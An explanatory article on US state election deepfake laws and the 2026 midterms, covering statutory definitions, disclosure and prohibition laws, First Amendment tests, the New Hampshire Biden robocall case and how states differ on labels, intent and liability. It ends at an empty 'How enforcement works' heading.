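# State election deepfake laws and the 2026 US midterms

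## What election deepfake laws are and the legal terms they depend on

Election deepfake laws are US state laws on audio, images and video made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a political candidate or official appears to say or do something they didn't. By July 2026, 31 states had one, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*, which describes that November's midterms as the laws' first major test. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state bills shows that only Texas and California had enacted one before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023, and the other states from 2024 on.

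On 3 November 2026 voters chose every member of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, along with many governors, state legislators and local officials. It was the first nationwide vote of President Donald Trump's second term. Democrats won control of both chambers. They flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54, and took about 255 of the 435 House seats by an Associated Press estimate, as Mesa reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

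A ballot like that mixes races under two bodies of law. States regulate campaigns for state and local office. The Federal Election Campaign Act governs money in races for Congress and the presidency, and the notices that tell viewers who paid for an ad. One clause of the Act, in the GPO (2014) edition of the US Code, makes its provisions "supersede and preempt" state law on elections to federal office. The clause's reach is less clear than that wording suggests. Federal Election Commission (FEC) guidance lists three areas where federal law displaces state law: the registration of political committees, the reporting of their money, and limits on contributions and spending. The regulation in FindLaw's *Effect on State law* (2025) leaves voting fraud "and similar offenses" to the states. But older FEC guidance also treats the Act as displacing state laws that require more disclosure in campaign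 ads than federal law does, and a state-mandated AI label on a US Senate ad looks very much like such a requirement.

Some state laws do not cover federal races. Texas's law applies only to state-level races, so it did not cover the state's 2026 U.S. Senate race, according to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law*. Congress had still not set a federal standard for election deepfakes as of August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*.

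### What counts as an election deepfake

The statutes use several names for roughly the same thing. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists Alabama's law as covering "materially deceptive" media, Vermont's as covering "synthetic media" and South Dakota's as covering a "deepfake". Definitions vary too. Public Citizen's definition covers depictions of a candidate that damage the candidate's reputation and deceive voters. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* defines a deepfake as any realistic AI portrayal of something that did not occur. A fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a child from a river is therefore a deepfake under Ballotpedia's definition but not Public Citizen's. Whether a law covers flattering fakes like this one matters in court.

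In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republicans' Senate campaign arm, released a deepfake ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appears to recite social media posts he had written years before. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the posts were real but Talarico never filmed the video, and that the words "AI-generated" appeared in easy-to-miss type in a lower corner. The ad is a deepfake even with that label, but the label may affect whether it is legal.

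Ordinary editing differs from a deepfake because it starts from a recording of something that happened, although a campaign that crops a photograph or cuts an interview off mid-sentence may still badly mislead people. Drafting a statute that distinguishes the two is hard. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, warn that a broad definition of AI can cover routine photo and video editing and even autocomplete, while a narrow one lets a deceiver tell the same lie with a different tool.

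AI footage of an anonymous crowd or an invented factory is synthetic media, a broader category that covers all AI-generated or AI-altered content, deceptive or not. It is not an election deepfake, because it doesn't attribute words or actions to a real candidate. A 2023 Republican National Committee ad consisted mostly of this kind of footage. It depicted an imagined future after President Joe Biden's re-election and carried the notice "Built entirely with AI imagery".

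Whether a video is parody depends on how viewers would understand it. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) describes a viral ad that cast the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman. Nobody who saw the ad could have thought it showed real events. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, most state laws apply only to fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and many add a satire exemption, a clause that excludes satire or parody from the law.

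Some ads don't fit neatly into these categories. In 2022 a group attacked Adrian Perkins, the mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, with a video that put his face on an actor's body and showed a school principal scolding him over crime and jobs. The ad carried a label about "deep learning computer technology", and the scene was obviously staged. Perkins still told Fortune (2024) that it resonated with voters, that he lacked the money and staff to counter it, and that it was one of many reasons he lost. His account is weak evidence that the ad affected votes, because it is a losing candidate's own judgement, but it does show that a labelled and fairly obvious fake can still worry its target.

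### Disclosure laws and prohibition laws

A disclosure law allows election deepfakes that carry a prescribed notice of AI use, while a prohibition law forbids certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver counts 31 states with election deepfake laws, of which 28 require disclosure and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) have prohibitions. Other trackers classify one or two states differently.

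Suppose someone fabricates a video of a candidate for governor confessing to a bribe. Louisiana's disclosure law lets the video circulate if it carries a warning about AI use. In Maryland, a label would not by itself make the video lawful, but prosecutors would still have to prove, among other things, that whoever spread it acted knowingly or recklessly and meant to influence a voting decision or something similar. Many states apply their laws only in an election window, a set number of days before the vote, most often 90. Many also give the depicted candidate a private right of action, the right to sue without waiting for the state to act.

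### How courts test a law on political speech

All of these laws regulate political speech, which, as Peck writes in *Deepfake Crackdowns*, is at the core of First Amendment protection. The usual reason given for protecting it is that voters need open argument about candidates to choose and remove officials, and that the officials who would enforce a restriction have a stake in who wins.

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of the speech's subject or message. A rule on fake videos of candidates is content-based because enforcing it requires someone to judge what a video depicts, whereas a police officer can enforce a night-time limit on loudspeakers without considering what is said. A viewpoint-based law is a content-based law that favours one side of a question. If a state banned fakes that made candidates look bad but allowed fakes that made them look good, a challenger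 could argue that it favoured candidates over their critics. Courts are even more suspicious of viewpoint-based laws than of other content-based laws.

Courts presume that content-based restrictions on speech are invalid and usually apply strict scrutiny. Under this test, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than the interest requires. Narrow tailoring has tended to be the problem for deepfake laws. In one California case, according to a slide presentation by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in the integrity of elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored.

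Courts apply a less strict test to disclosure laws, at least in principle. A required label is compelled disclosure, which makes speakers add words but does not stop them from speaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023), the Supreme Court required a "substantial relation" between notices that name an ad's sponsor and a sufficiently important government interest. It upheld the notices because they inform voters and "do not prevent anyone from speaking".

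The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons why that reasoning might not apply to AI labels. Knowing that an ad was made with AI may matter less to voters than knowing who paid for it. A label that takes up much of a short ad could burden speech too heavily. And in 2021, in a case about charity donors, the Court added a narrow-tailoring requirement to the disclosure test. Some lower courts have since applied that requirement to campaign notices, though some notices have survived it. The Congressional Research Service was more definite about an outright ban, saying that courts would probably strike it down.

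Lawyers call the more lenient test for disclosure requirements "exacting scrutiny", but the Supreme Court has also used that term for something close to strict scrutiny, including in its main decision on lies.

### Why a lie can be protected speech

That decision is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The federal Stolen Valor Act made that false claim a crime. The Court struck down the law 6–3.

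Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the government's argument that false statements have no First Amendment value of their own. There are old exceptions for some kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and true threats, but none for falsehood in general. The Act punished a lie told to anyone, anywhere, whether or not the liar gained by it, and Kennedy saw no clear limit to the government's power if it could list subjects on which lying was a crime. The government also had no evidence that false claims lowered the public's regard for the medal. Counterspeech, the answering of false speech with true speech, had already worked, since the press exposed Alvarez and people ridiculed him online. A public database of medal winners would have protected the medal's reputation while restricting less speech.

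Kennedy's opinion was a plurality, short of the five votes needed for a majority, according to U.S. Courts' *Holding*. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but applied intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits. The Free Speech Center's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* quotes Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which would have denied protection to false statements that "inflict real harm" and serve no legitimate interest. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

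Both sides in the deepfake cases can draw on *Alvarez*. Kennedy stressed that the Act targeted "falsity and nothing more", and he left intact the laws against perjury and against impersonating a government officer. A state can reply that its deepfake law targets more than falsity, namely a forged likeness of a real person, an intent to deceive, and an injury to voters or the candidate. Challengers answer that changing a voter's mind is not an injury that fraud and defamation law recognises, and that a government list of forbidden falsehoods would do the most damage in politics. The challengers' argument seems stronger against a broad statute than against one confined to, for example, forged recordings that give voters the wrong election day.

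Defamation law, which is older than deepfake laws, lets a person sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation, and it has no exemption for statements made with AI. But since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue over statements about their official conduct have had to prove actual malice, and courts later extended the rule to other public figures, including candidates. Actual malice means that the speaker made the statement "with knowledge that it was false or with reckless disregard" for its truth, whether or not they acted out of spite. A staffer who forges a bribery confession meets this standard, but a supporter who shares the clip honestly believing it is real does not. According to MultiState, some state deepfake laws also cover people who merely should have known that the content was fake, which is easier to prove than actual malice.

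Parody gets further protection because no reasonable person takes it as a statement of fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court denied a well-known preacher damages for the distress a crude magazine parody caused him.

For a candidate, the practical weakness of defamation law is that it is slow. Damages awarded a year after the election come too late for voters to change their votes.

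### How a challenge reaches a judge

To ask a federal court to strike down a law, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury from the law or a credible threat of one. A satirist who makes fake videos of candidates and plans to post another inside the election window can usually show such a threat before any prosecution begins, but a voter's general objection to censorship is usually not enough.

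The challenger normally wants an injunction, a court order that stops enforcement of the law. A preliminary injunction lasts only while the case runs. Judges grant one if they think the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction against a California deepfake law in October 2024. A permanent injunction comes at the end of a case, and by August 2026 both California and Hawaii were under permanent injunctions. The preliminary ruling is often important in election cases because the vote may be over before the final judgment.

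Challenges also differ in how much of the law they attack. A facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law in general. An as-applied challenge asks only that the state not use the law against particular speech, so a state that loses one can still enforce the law against everyone else. The Supreme Court has upheld the federal sponsor notice requirements against both kinds of challenge. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) it upheld them on their face, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) it upheld them as applied to a film about a presidential candidate and the ads that promoted it.

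### Late deception and official truth

The main argument for these laws is about time. Public Citizen fears that a video could be released days or hours before an election, too late to debunk it. Free-speech doctrine leaves room for this concern. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy quoted a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, which said the remedy for falsehood is more speech "if there be time". Alvarez's critics had plenty of time to respond, but a candidate for county office who learns of a forged recording on the Sunday before the vote has little, and may have no press coverage or money for a reply.

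The argument against deepfake laws is that enforcing one requires an official or a judge to rule that a political message is false, could mislead a reasonable person and is not satire. The official may belong to a party on the ballot. Kennedy wrote that the American tradition stands against "Oceania's Ministry of Truth", the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, from the free-speech group FIRE, compares the alarm over deepfakes with an 1858 attack on the telegraph as "too fast for the truth". Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence of harm before restricting speech, though they do not prove that this alarm is false.

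Time pressure also counts against the laws. If a judge wrongly orders a genuine recording or a joke off the air in the last week of a campaign, no appeal can restore it before people vote.

Some critics of the laws accept that the danger is real. Powers Gardner and Cleland cite a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that someone used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud. They propose punishing narrow kinds of election deception, whatever tool produced them. Peck notes that rules aimed at deception pose less of a threat to lawful speech than rules aimed at AI, but may be hard to enforce before a fake reaches voters.

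## 2019 to early 2024: the first state laws and the New Hampshire robocall

Texas and California passed the first two election deepfake laws in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Their legislators were mostly guarding against something that hadn't happened yet. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 972 (Berman)* (2022) lists three incidents that the sponsor of California's 2019 bill cited, none of which was an AI fake of a candidate in an American race. Someone had slowed down a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, which takes no AI. In Gabon, suspicion that a video of the president was a deepfake had led soldiers to attempt a coup. A Belgian party had commissioned a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgians to abandon international climate accords.

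### Texas: a crime with a 30-day window

Bryan Hughes, the state senator who wrote Texas's SB 751, doubted that the Constitution would allow a complete ban on deepfakes. In his statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), he proposed a narrow limit around elections, where he thought the threat might be greatest. The bill passed the Senate with no votes against and the House by 141 to 3, and took effect on 1 September 2019.

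The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) defines a "deep fake video" as one "created with the intent to deceive" that seems to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality". An earlier version covered only videos made with AI, but a substitute bill dropped that condition, according to the Texas House Elections Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2019). The law therefore covers a video faked by hand with ordinary editing software, but not a cloned voice on the radio or a doctored photograph, even if made with AI. It is also unclear whether speaking is an "action", so the law may not cover a video of a fake speech, one of the most obvious deepfakes to make.

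To be convicted, a person must make such a video intending to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election, and must also cause it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election. A supporter who only reposts someone else's fake commits no offence, and neither does a person who makes one but never releases it. The offence is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

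The law exempts neither labelled videos nor satire. A defendant who had labelled a video or made an obvious joke would have to argue that he never meant to deceive anyone.

### California: a label and a lawsuit

California's AB 730, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, became law on 3 October 2019. It replaced a 1998 statute on campaign photographs that had a candidate's image pasted into them, or someone else's image pasted in beside the candidate. California passed the older law in response to an Illinois candidate who had put his face on another person's body to make it look as though he had attended a bill signing.

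The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) covers intentionally manipulated images, audio and video of a candidate that circulate within 60 days of an election with that candidate on the ballot. It applies only if a reasonable person would think the result was authentic and would also come away with a fundamentally different understanding than the "unaltered, original version" would give. The second condition protects routine editing, such as brightening a photograph, because it doesn't change what a viewer learns. But that condition is dated, because a video that an AI system generates from a written prompt has no original version to compare it with.

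The law applies only to someone who distributes the fake with actual malice, the knowing-or-reckless standard from defamation law, and who intends either to damage the candidate's reputation or to trick someone into voting "for or against" the candidate. The words "for or against" mean that a campaign's flattering fake of its own candidate could also break the law.

The fake is lawful if it carries a notice reading "This video has been manipulated" (or "image" or "audio"). In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. In audio, a speaker must read it at the beginning and the end, and every two minutes in longer recordings.

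AB 730 let the depicted candidate sue for damages and for a court order against distribution, but it created no crime. It required courts to hear these cases ahead of most others. Candidates must prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil suits usually require, and the court may make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. The law exempts satire, broadcasters paid to air the material, and news outlets that tell their audience it is false or in doubt. It also leaves intact online platforms' federal immunity for what their users post.

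### How the two models differ

If a campaign aide forged a video of an opponent taking a bribe and posted it 45 days before the vote, the opponent could sue immediately in California, but the posting would fall outside the period Texas's law covers. Adding the prescribed label would make the video lawful in California, but in Texas the label would only be evidence about the aide's intent. If the forgery were an audio recording, only California's law would apply.

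The laws also differ in what they can do before people vote. SB 751 lets prosecutors punish the forger but provides no way to get the video taken down. California's AB 730 was meant to provide one, but critics doubted that it could. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730 (Berman)* (2019) quotes the state's news publishers, who cited a 2016 appeals court decision against an Ohio law on false campaign statements. They argued that AB 730 shared one of the Ohio law's faults, since neither guaranteed a ruling before election day. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union of California added that a candidate could sue to make a genuine recording look fake. Berman himself had warned about this "liar's dividend", in which people can more easily dismiss real evidence once fakes are common.

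Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, supported the bill. He argued that deepfakes add nothing to public debate, and that the bill used the same knowing-or-reckless standard that already strips First Amendment protection from defamation of public officials. The second argument is a good response to the complaint that the law would catch honest mistakes, but a weaker response to the publishers' point about timing.

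### Little use, and what can be inferred from it

Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, invoked the Texas law within seven weeks of its taking effect. He asked for a criminal investigation of a rival, Tony Buzbee, over an ad that displayed a text message on a phone. Buzbee acknowledged to FOX 26 Houston that the graphic was an artistic rendering but said a real text existed (*Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*). Turner's campaign also accused him of altering a photograph to widen the mayor's nose. But the head of the forensic firm that had reviewed the ad for Turner's side told KPRC 2 that he wasn't aware of any law the ad had broken (*Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee*, 2019).

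In spring 2024, a clearer fake fell outside the law. A political action committee, Club for Growth Action, mailed voters a doctored picture of the Texas House speaker, Dade Phelan, hugging Nancy Pelosi. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the mailer contained photographs, not video, and went out just before the 30-day window opened. The chair of the House's AI committee asked, "What's a video but multiple images played really quickly?" He thought the legislature might need to update the law.

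Critics doubted from the start that the Texas law was constitutional. TribTalk published *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) less than two weeks after it took effect. In 2023 a state appeals court struck down a neighbouring subsection, according to the National Law Review (2024). That subsection made it a crime to pretend that a campaign message came from someone else, and FIRE reports that the court found it an overly broad restriction on core political speech. The deepfake subsection stayed in force. *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026) reports that a candidate for lieutenant governor cited it in a police complaint in September 2026.

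California's law, AB 730, had even less visible effect. In June 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff knew of no case brought under it and no lawsuit against it. The only effect they found was that the deepfake app Impressions had removed its Donald Trump option in September 2020, partly over concerns about the law. The legislature still extended the law through 2026. Mirell (2023), in *Deepfakes Remain A Threat Ahead Of 2024 Elections*, also found no reported cases and suggested that the law had too many loopholes, including the short period it covered, its demanding intent requirement and the immunity of platforms.

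The record shows that nobody had tested California's model in court as of mid-2022, but it's hard to conclude much from the lack of cases. A law that deterred every forger would produce none, and neither would a law that nobody needed or could use. Reported cases also miss some uses of a law, such as a lawyer's letter that gets a video taken down. People who drop a joke for fear of a lawsuit seldom announce it, so the lack of cases is weak support for the committee staff's inference that an extension was unlikely to do major harm. The Impressions episode could be either a success or an example of chilled speech, depending on what the app's users would have made.

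### The 2023 laws

Minnesota, Michigan and Washington passed their laws in 2023, when cheap AI generators were widely available and fakes were appearing in the presidential campaign. Mirell mentions a fake video of Ron DeSantis dropping out of the race and fake images of Trump kissing Dr. Anthony Fauci. The Republican National Committee also released an AI-made ad about a second Biden term that year. These fakes explain the timing better than anything that had happened under the 2019 laws.

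The new statutes followed the two existing models. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) describes Minnesota's as a prohibition law whose intent requirement repeats Texas's almost word for word. It is otherwise broader than Texas's law, covering audio and images as well as video, with a 90-day window. The fake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and the depicted person must not have consented. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A state legislator who had posted deepfakes of Kamala Harris later challenged the law in court.

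Washington and Michigan chose to require disclosure. Washington's notice, like California's, must state that the media has been manipulated. Michigan's law, unlike the 2019 laws, refers specifically to AI.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

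Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1 (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, but admitted that he had acted without Phillips's knowledge (Perkins Coie, 2024). He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

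The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) is based on the Truth in Caller ID Act because the calls displayed a false number. A human impressionist using the same false number could have faced the same penalty. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had already settled for $1 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

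New Hampshire charged Kramer under laws that also predated the technology, with 26 offences, 13 of them felonies, for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, he admitted organising the calls. His lawyers argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it (WMUR, *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls*, 2025). The jury acquitted him on every count (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025), but the FCC's fine still stood.

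Larkin calls the robocall a catalyst for legislation in many states, including New Hampshire. Legislators kept citing it, probably because earlier warnings had relied on foreign incidents or crude edits, whereas this was a cheap AI imitation of a sitting president that reached voters just before they voted. Larkin counted 18 states with laws on manipulated campaign media by January 2025, up from the five that had acted by the end of 2023. The robocall was not the only cause of that growth, because 2024 was also a presidential election year in which anyone could use an AI generator.

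The case supports the laws that existed at the time less than it appears to. Texas's law would not have covered the call, because the call was audio. California's might not have covered it either, because it requires intent to harm a candidate's reputation or to trick people into voting for or against the candidate. Kramer's message told people to stay home, so a case under that law might have depended on proving that he meant to make Biden look bad. Supporters of deepfake laws can argue from the acquittal that older election crimes don't fit AI impersonation, but the jury may have believed that Kramer meant the calls as a warning, or accepted that the primary didn't count. Opponents can answer that the government imposed a $6 million fine without a deepfake law.

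### The 2024 election

The robocall turned out to be unusual. After the November election, Tuquero reported that the expected surge of AI misinformation had not happened. False stories about voting machines and mail-in ballots spread widely, but mostly through plain text, staged videos and genuine footage taken out of context. Most of the incidents in a Purdue University database of political deepfakes were satire. Politicians also benefited from the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, as when Trump wrongly claimed that a photo of a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated.

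Daniel Schiff, one of the Purdue researchers, thought state laws, bans and public attention had helped. That's possible, but Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under the state laws in that election and called them "largely symbolic", so any effect must have come through deterrence or through the policies of AI companies and platforms.

Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, thought AI fakes had influenced people's thinking and would continue to, but he did not think they had changed the outcome. Zeve Sanderson of New York University cautioned in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* that researchers still lacked a rigorous picture of who had used generative AI at scale, and for what. Both were judging the fakes that people noticed in 2024, which were made with that year's tools.

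## 2024 to 2026: what the laws of 31 states require and how they are enforced

State legislatures kept passing election deepfake laws after the quiet election of 2024, though more slowly. Public Citizen's tracker shows that five states had such laws before 2024 and 16 more passed them that year. Seven more followed in 2025 (Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota, Montana, Nevada, Rhode Island and Pennsylvania), bringing the total to 28 by January 2026. Maine, Vermont and Tennessee passed laws in March, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June.

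Each of these laws had support from both parties, but Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and Virginia's vetoed two more in March 2025. In Texas, five election deepfake bills failed in June 2025, so the state went into the midterms with its 2019 law, which covers only video.

### Why the counts disagree

The additions come to 33 states, the same figure that Ryan (2026) published for Ballotpedia in July 2026 in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. The total falls to 31 without Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025, about three months after it passed, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down. Public Citizen seems to leave both out, which would explain why its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* calls Maryland the 30th state when its own tracker shows that 31 others had already passed a law.

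NCSL also counted 31 states, but apparently not exactly the same ones. Axios reported that NCSL's August count included 29 states with laws in effect and two, California and Hawaii, where courts had permanently enjoined the laws. If Public Citizen doesn't count Hawaii, it must include a state that NCSL omits. Lists like these differ partly because some include laws that aren't specifically about elections. For example, WashU Law lists a New Jersey statute that makes some deepfakes a crime, while Public Citizen's tracker shows only unpassed bills there.

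WashU Law lists three California laws from 2024 and reports court rulings against two of them, so it is also too simple to call California's law blocked. The third, AB 2355, requires political committees to put the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" on their ads.

Excluding California and Hawaii, 26 of the 28 disclosure states have laws in effect in August 2026. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1571* (2024) is a disclosure law, at least as enacted, because it allows manipulated media in campaign communications that disclose the manipulation. MultiState instead counts Oregon as a fourth prohibition state, alongside Maryland, Minnesota and Texas. Ryan also counts four prohibitions but doesn't name them, and the fourth may be California's blocked law.

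### What content a law covers

Michigan regulates both the use of AI and deception, through two laws that took effect on the same day in February 2024.

The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a label on any paid political ad containing an image, audio or video made "in whole or substantially" with AI, even if the ad couldn't deceive anyone. For example, an ad showing a candidate's name over an AI-made sunrise needs a label. The *Michigan Election Law*, by contrast, covers "materially deceptive media", meaning AI-made material that falsely shows a person's speech or conduct and that a reasonable viewer would take as real. Tennessee's new law resembles the Campaign Finance Act. It requires a notice on political ads made entirely or partly with generative AI, according to State and Federal Communications (2026), a lobbying compliance firm.

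The Florida Senate's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024) requires a label only on AI content that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not actually occur" and that someone created to injure a candidate or to deceive people about a ballot issue. The label itself mentions only the use of AI. A paid ad with AI footage of an anonymous rioting crowd therefore needs a label in Michigan but not in Florida. As with Texas's law, it is unclear whether speaking counts as an "action".

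The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) is meant to exclude ordinary editing. It covers content only if AI changed "the meaning or significance" that a reasonable person would take from it, so brightening a photograph with an AI tool isn't covered. Oregon's legislature reused the comparison with an "unaltered, original version" from California's 2019 law, which is hard to apply to videos that never had an original.

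Louisiana's wording may be the narrowest of these. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 459* (2026) applies to an ad that would falsely appear to be an authentic record of a candidate's speech or conduct "and" would falsely appear to replace someone's likeness with the candidate's. Read literally, the second condition describes a face swap, so a criminal defendant could argue that the law doesn't cover a cloned voice over genuine footage, which replaces nobody's likeness. Phelps Dunbar's *Louisiana Targets AI Use in Political Communications and Digital Content* (2026) describes the law more broadly, as covering any AI manipulation of a candidate's image, likeness or voice. The bill's statement of purpose also mentions voices, which supports the broader reading.

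State laws differ on deepfakes that flatter a candidate. Colorado's law doesn't require harm, so a campaign that fabricates a video of its own candidate pulling a child from a river has to label it. Under Michigan's election law, prosecutors would have to show that the campaign meant to hurt a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. They could argue that the rescue video hurts the opponent's chances, but that probably stretches the law beyond what the legislature intended.

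### What the label must say

Florida's label reads "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)". Michigan's election law suggests a notice that the video was altered by technical means and "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", but allows equivalent wording. Florida's label would apply equally to an ad that used AI to invent a confession and one that used AI to draw a map, while viewers could learn from Michigan's notice that the confession never happened.

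The format rules are more exact than the wording rules. In Florida, the notice on a video must be readable throughout and take up at least 4 percent of the picture's height. In any audio, the notice must last at least three seconds. Michigan's election law requires the notice for the whole of a deceptive video, and if the maker altered an existing recording, the ad must also tell viewers where to find the original. Few other label rules let viewers check a fake against its source. For paid ads that merely use AI, Michigan's campaign finance law requires only four seconds of text and three seconds of speech.

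Colorado goes further, requiring a prescribed 18-word notice that the ad contains speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The type must be at least as large as the largest other text in the ad. A campaign that wanted to fill half the screen with an opponent's name would have to print the notice in letters at least that large, so in practice it would shrink the name. Of the label rules described here, this one comes closest to the oversized notice that worried the Congressional Research Service.

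Colorado also regulates metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a digital file. The metadata must include the notice, the name of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. As far as technically feasible, it must also be hard for later users to remove. The legislature made the metadata part of its definition of a "clear and conspicuous" notice, so an ad with a correct on-screen label but no metadata still breaks the law. Voters will almost never look at the metadata, but it can help investigators trace a fake, unless their copy was made by filming a screen. Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists Washington State as also requiring metadata.

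At the other extreme, Oregon's law requires an ad to disclose that it uses a manipulated recording or image, but doesn't prescribe the disclosure's size, duration or exact wording. This burdens speakers less but allows tiny type, which was the problem with the Talarico ad's label.

### When the law applies and what the speaker must intend

Michigan's election law applies for 90 days before any election. Colorado's applies for 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. The Colorado Department of State's *Deepfake Guidance Document* adds that an ad released earlier is covered if it's still running when the period begins. The Florida, Oregon, Louisiana and Maryland laws have no fixed election window. But Louisiana's covers an ad only if it expressly asks for a vote or can't reasonably be read any other way, and closeness to the election is one factor in deciding whether an ad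 meets that test.

A law that applies only shortly before an election restricts less speech, which may help the state defend it in court, and it covers the days when a fake is hardest to rebut. But it misses a fake that spreads four months before the vote, which can still shape how voters see a little-known candidate.

Intent requirements vary even more. To convict under Michigan's election law, prosecutors must prove that the distributor

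- knew the media falsely represented the person,
- meant to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and
- meant to change votes by making people believe the fake.

They must also show that the harm and the change in votes were both reasonably likely. A supporter who forwards a convincing clip without checking it commits no crime. In Colorado, it's enough that the distributor knew the candidate hadn't said or done what the ad depicts, or recklessly disregarded that fact. Oregon's disclosure duty doesn't depend on the distributor's state of mind.

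Every requirement that protects an honest mistake or a joke also gives a deliberate forger something to contest, and a campaign can keep contesting it until the election is over. Michigan's law is among the better protected against the complaint that it punishes innocent speech, but for the same reason, cases under it are difficult to win.

### Who is responsible for the ad

A deepfake ad may pass through a consultant, a campaign, a television station and a social media platform before a voter sees it. States differ on which of these they hold responsible.

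Texas's law covers only people who both made the video and had it published. Michigan's election law covers people who distribute a deepfake or agree with someone else to distribute it. Florida's criminal penalty applies to whoever is named in another required notice as having paid for, sponsored or approved the ad. This makes the defendant easy to find when a campaign follows the ordinary sponsorship rules. But if an anonymous group leaves its name off, there seems to be no obvious defendant for the AI offence under the law's wording.

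Platforms mostly avoid liability under these laws. Colorado's law leaves intact platforms' federal immunity for users' posts and also excludes companies that supply the AI tools. Oregon's law excludes websites and platforms paid to carry the material. Under Michigan's campaign finance law, a news site or similar publisher can protect itself by telling advertisers in a written policy to include the label.

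Broadcasters usually get an exemption for paid ads too, because federal law requires stations to air certain ads from legally qualified candidates. Maryland exempts stations for those ads, but for other paid ads it protects a station only if the station made a good-faith effort to establish that the ad wasn't a deceptive deepfake. A small station with one person handling ad sales may find that hard to do at short notice.

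News organisations can generally show a deepfake in order to report on it. Colorado and Oregon require a broadcaster to make clear that the material's authenticity is in question, and a newspaper or news site to state that the material doesn't accurately represent the candidate. Michigan's election law contains no separate news exemption, but a reporter exposing a fake would lack the intent to deceive voters. Most states also exempt satire.

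### How enforcement works

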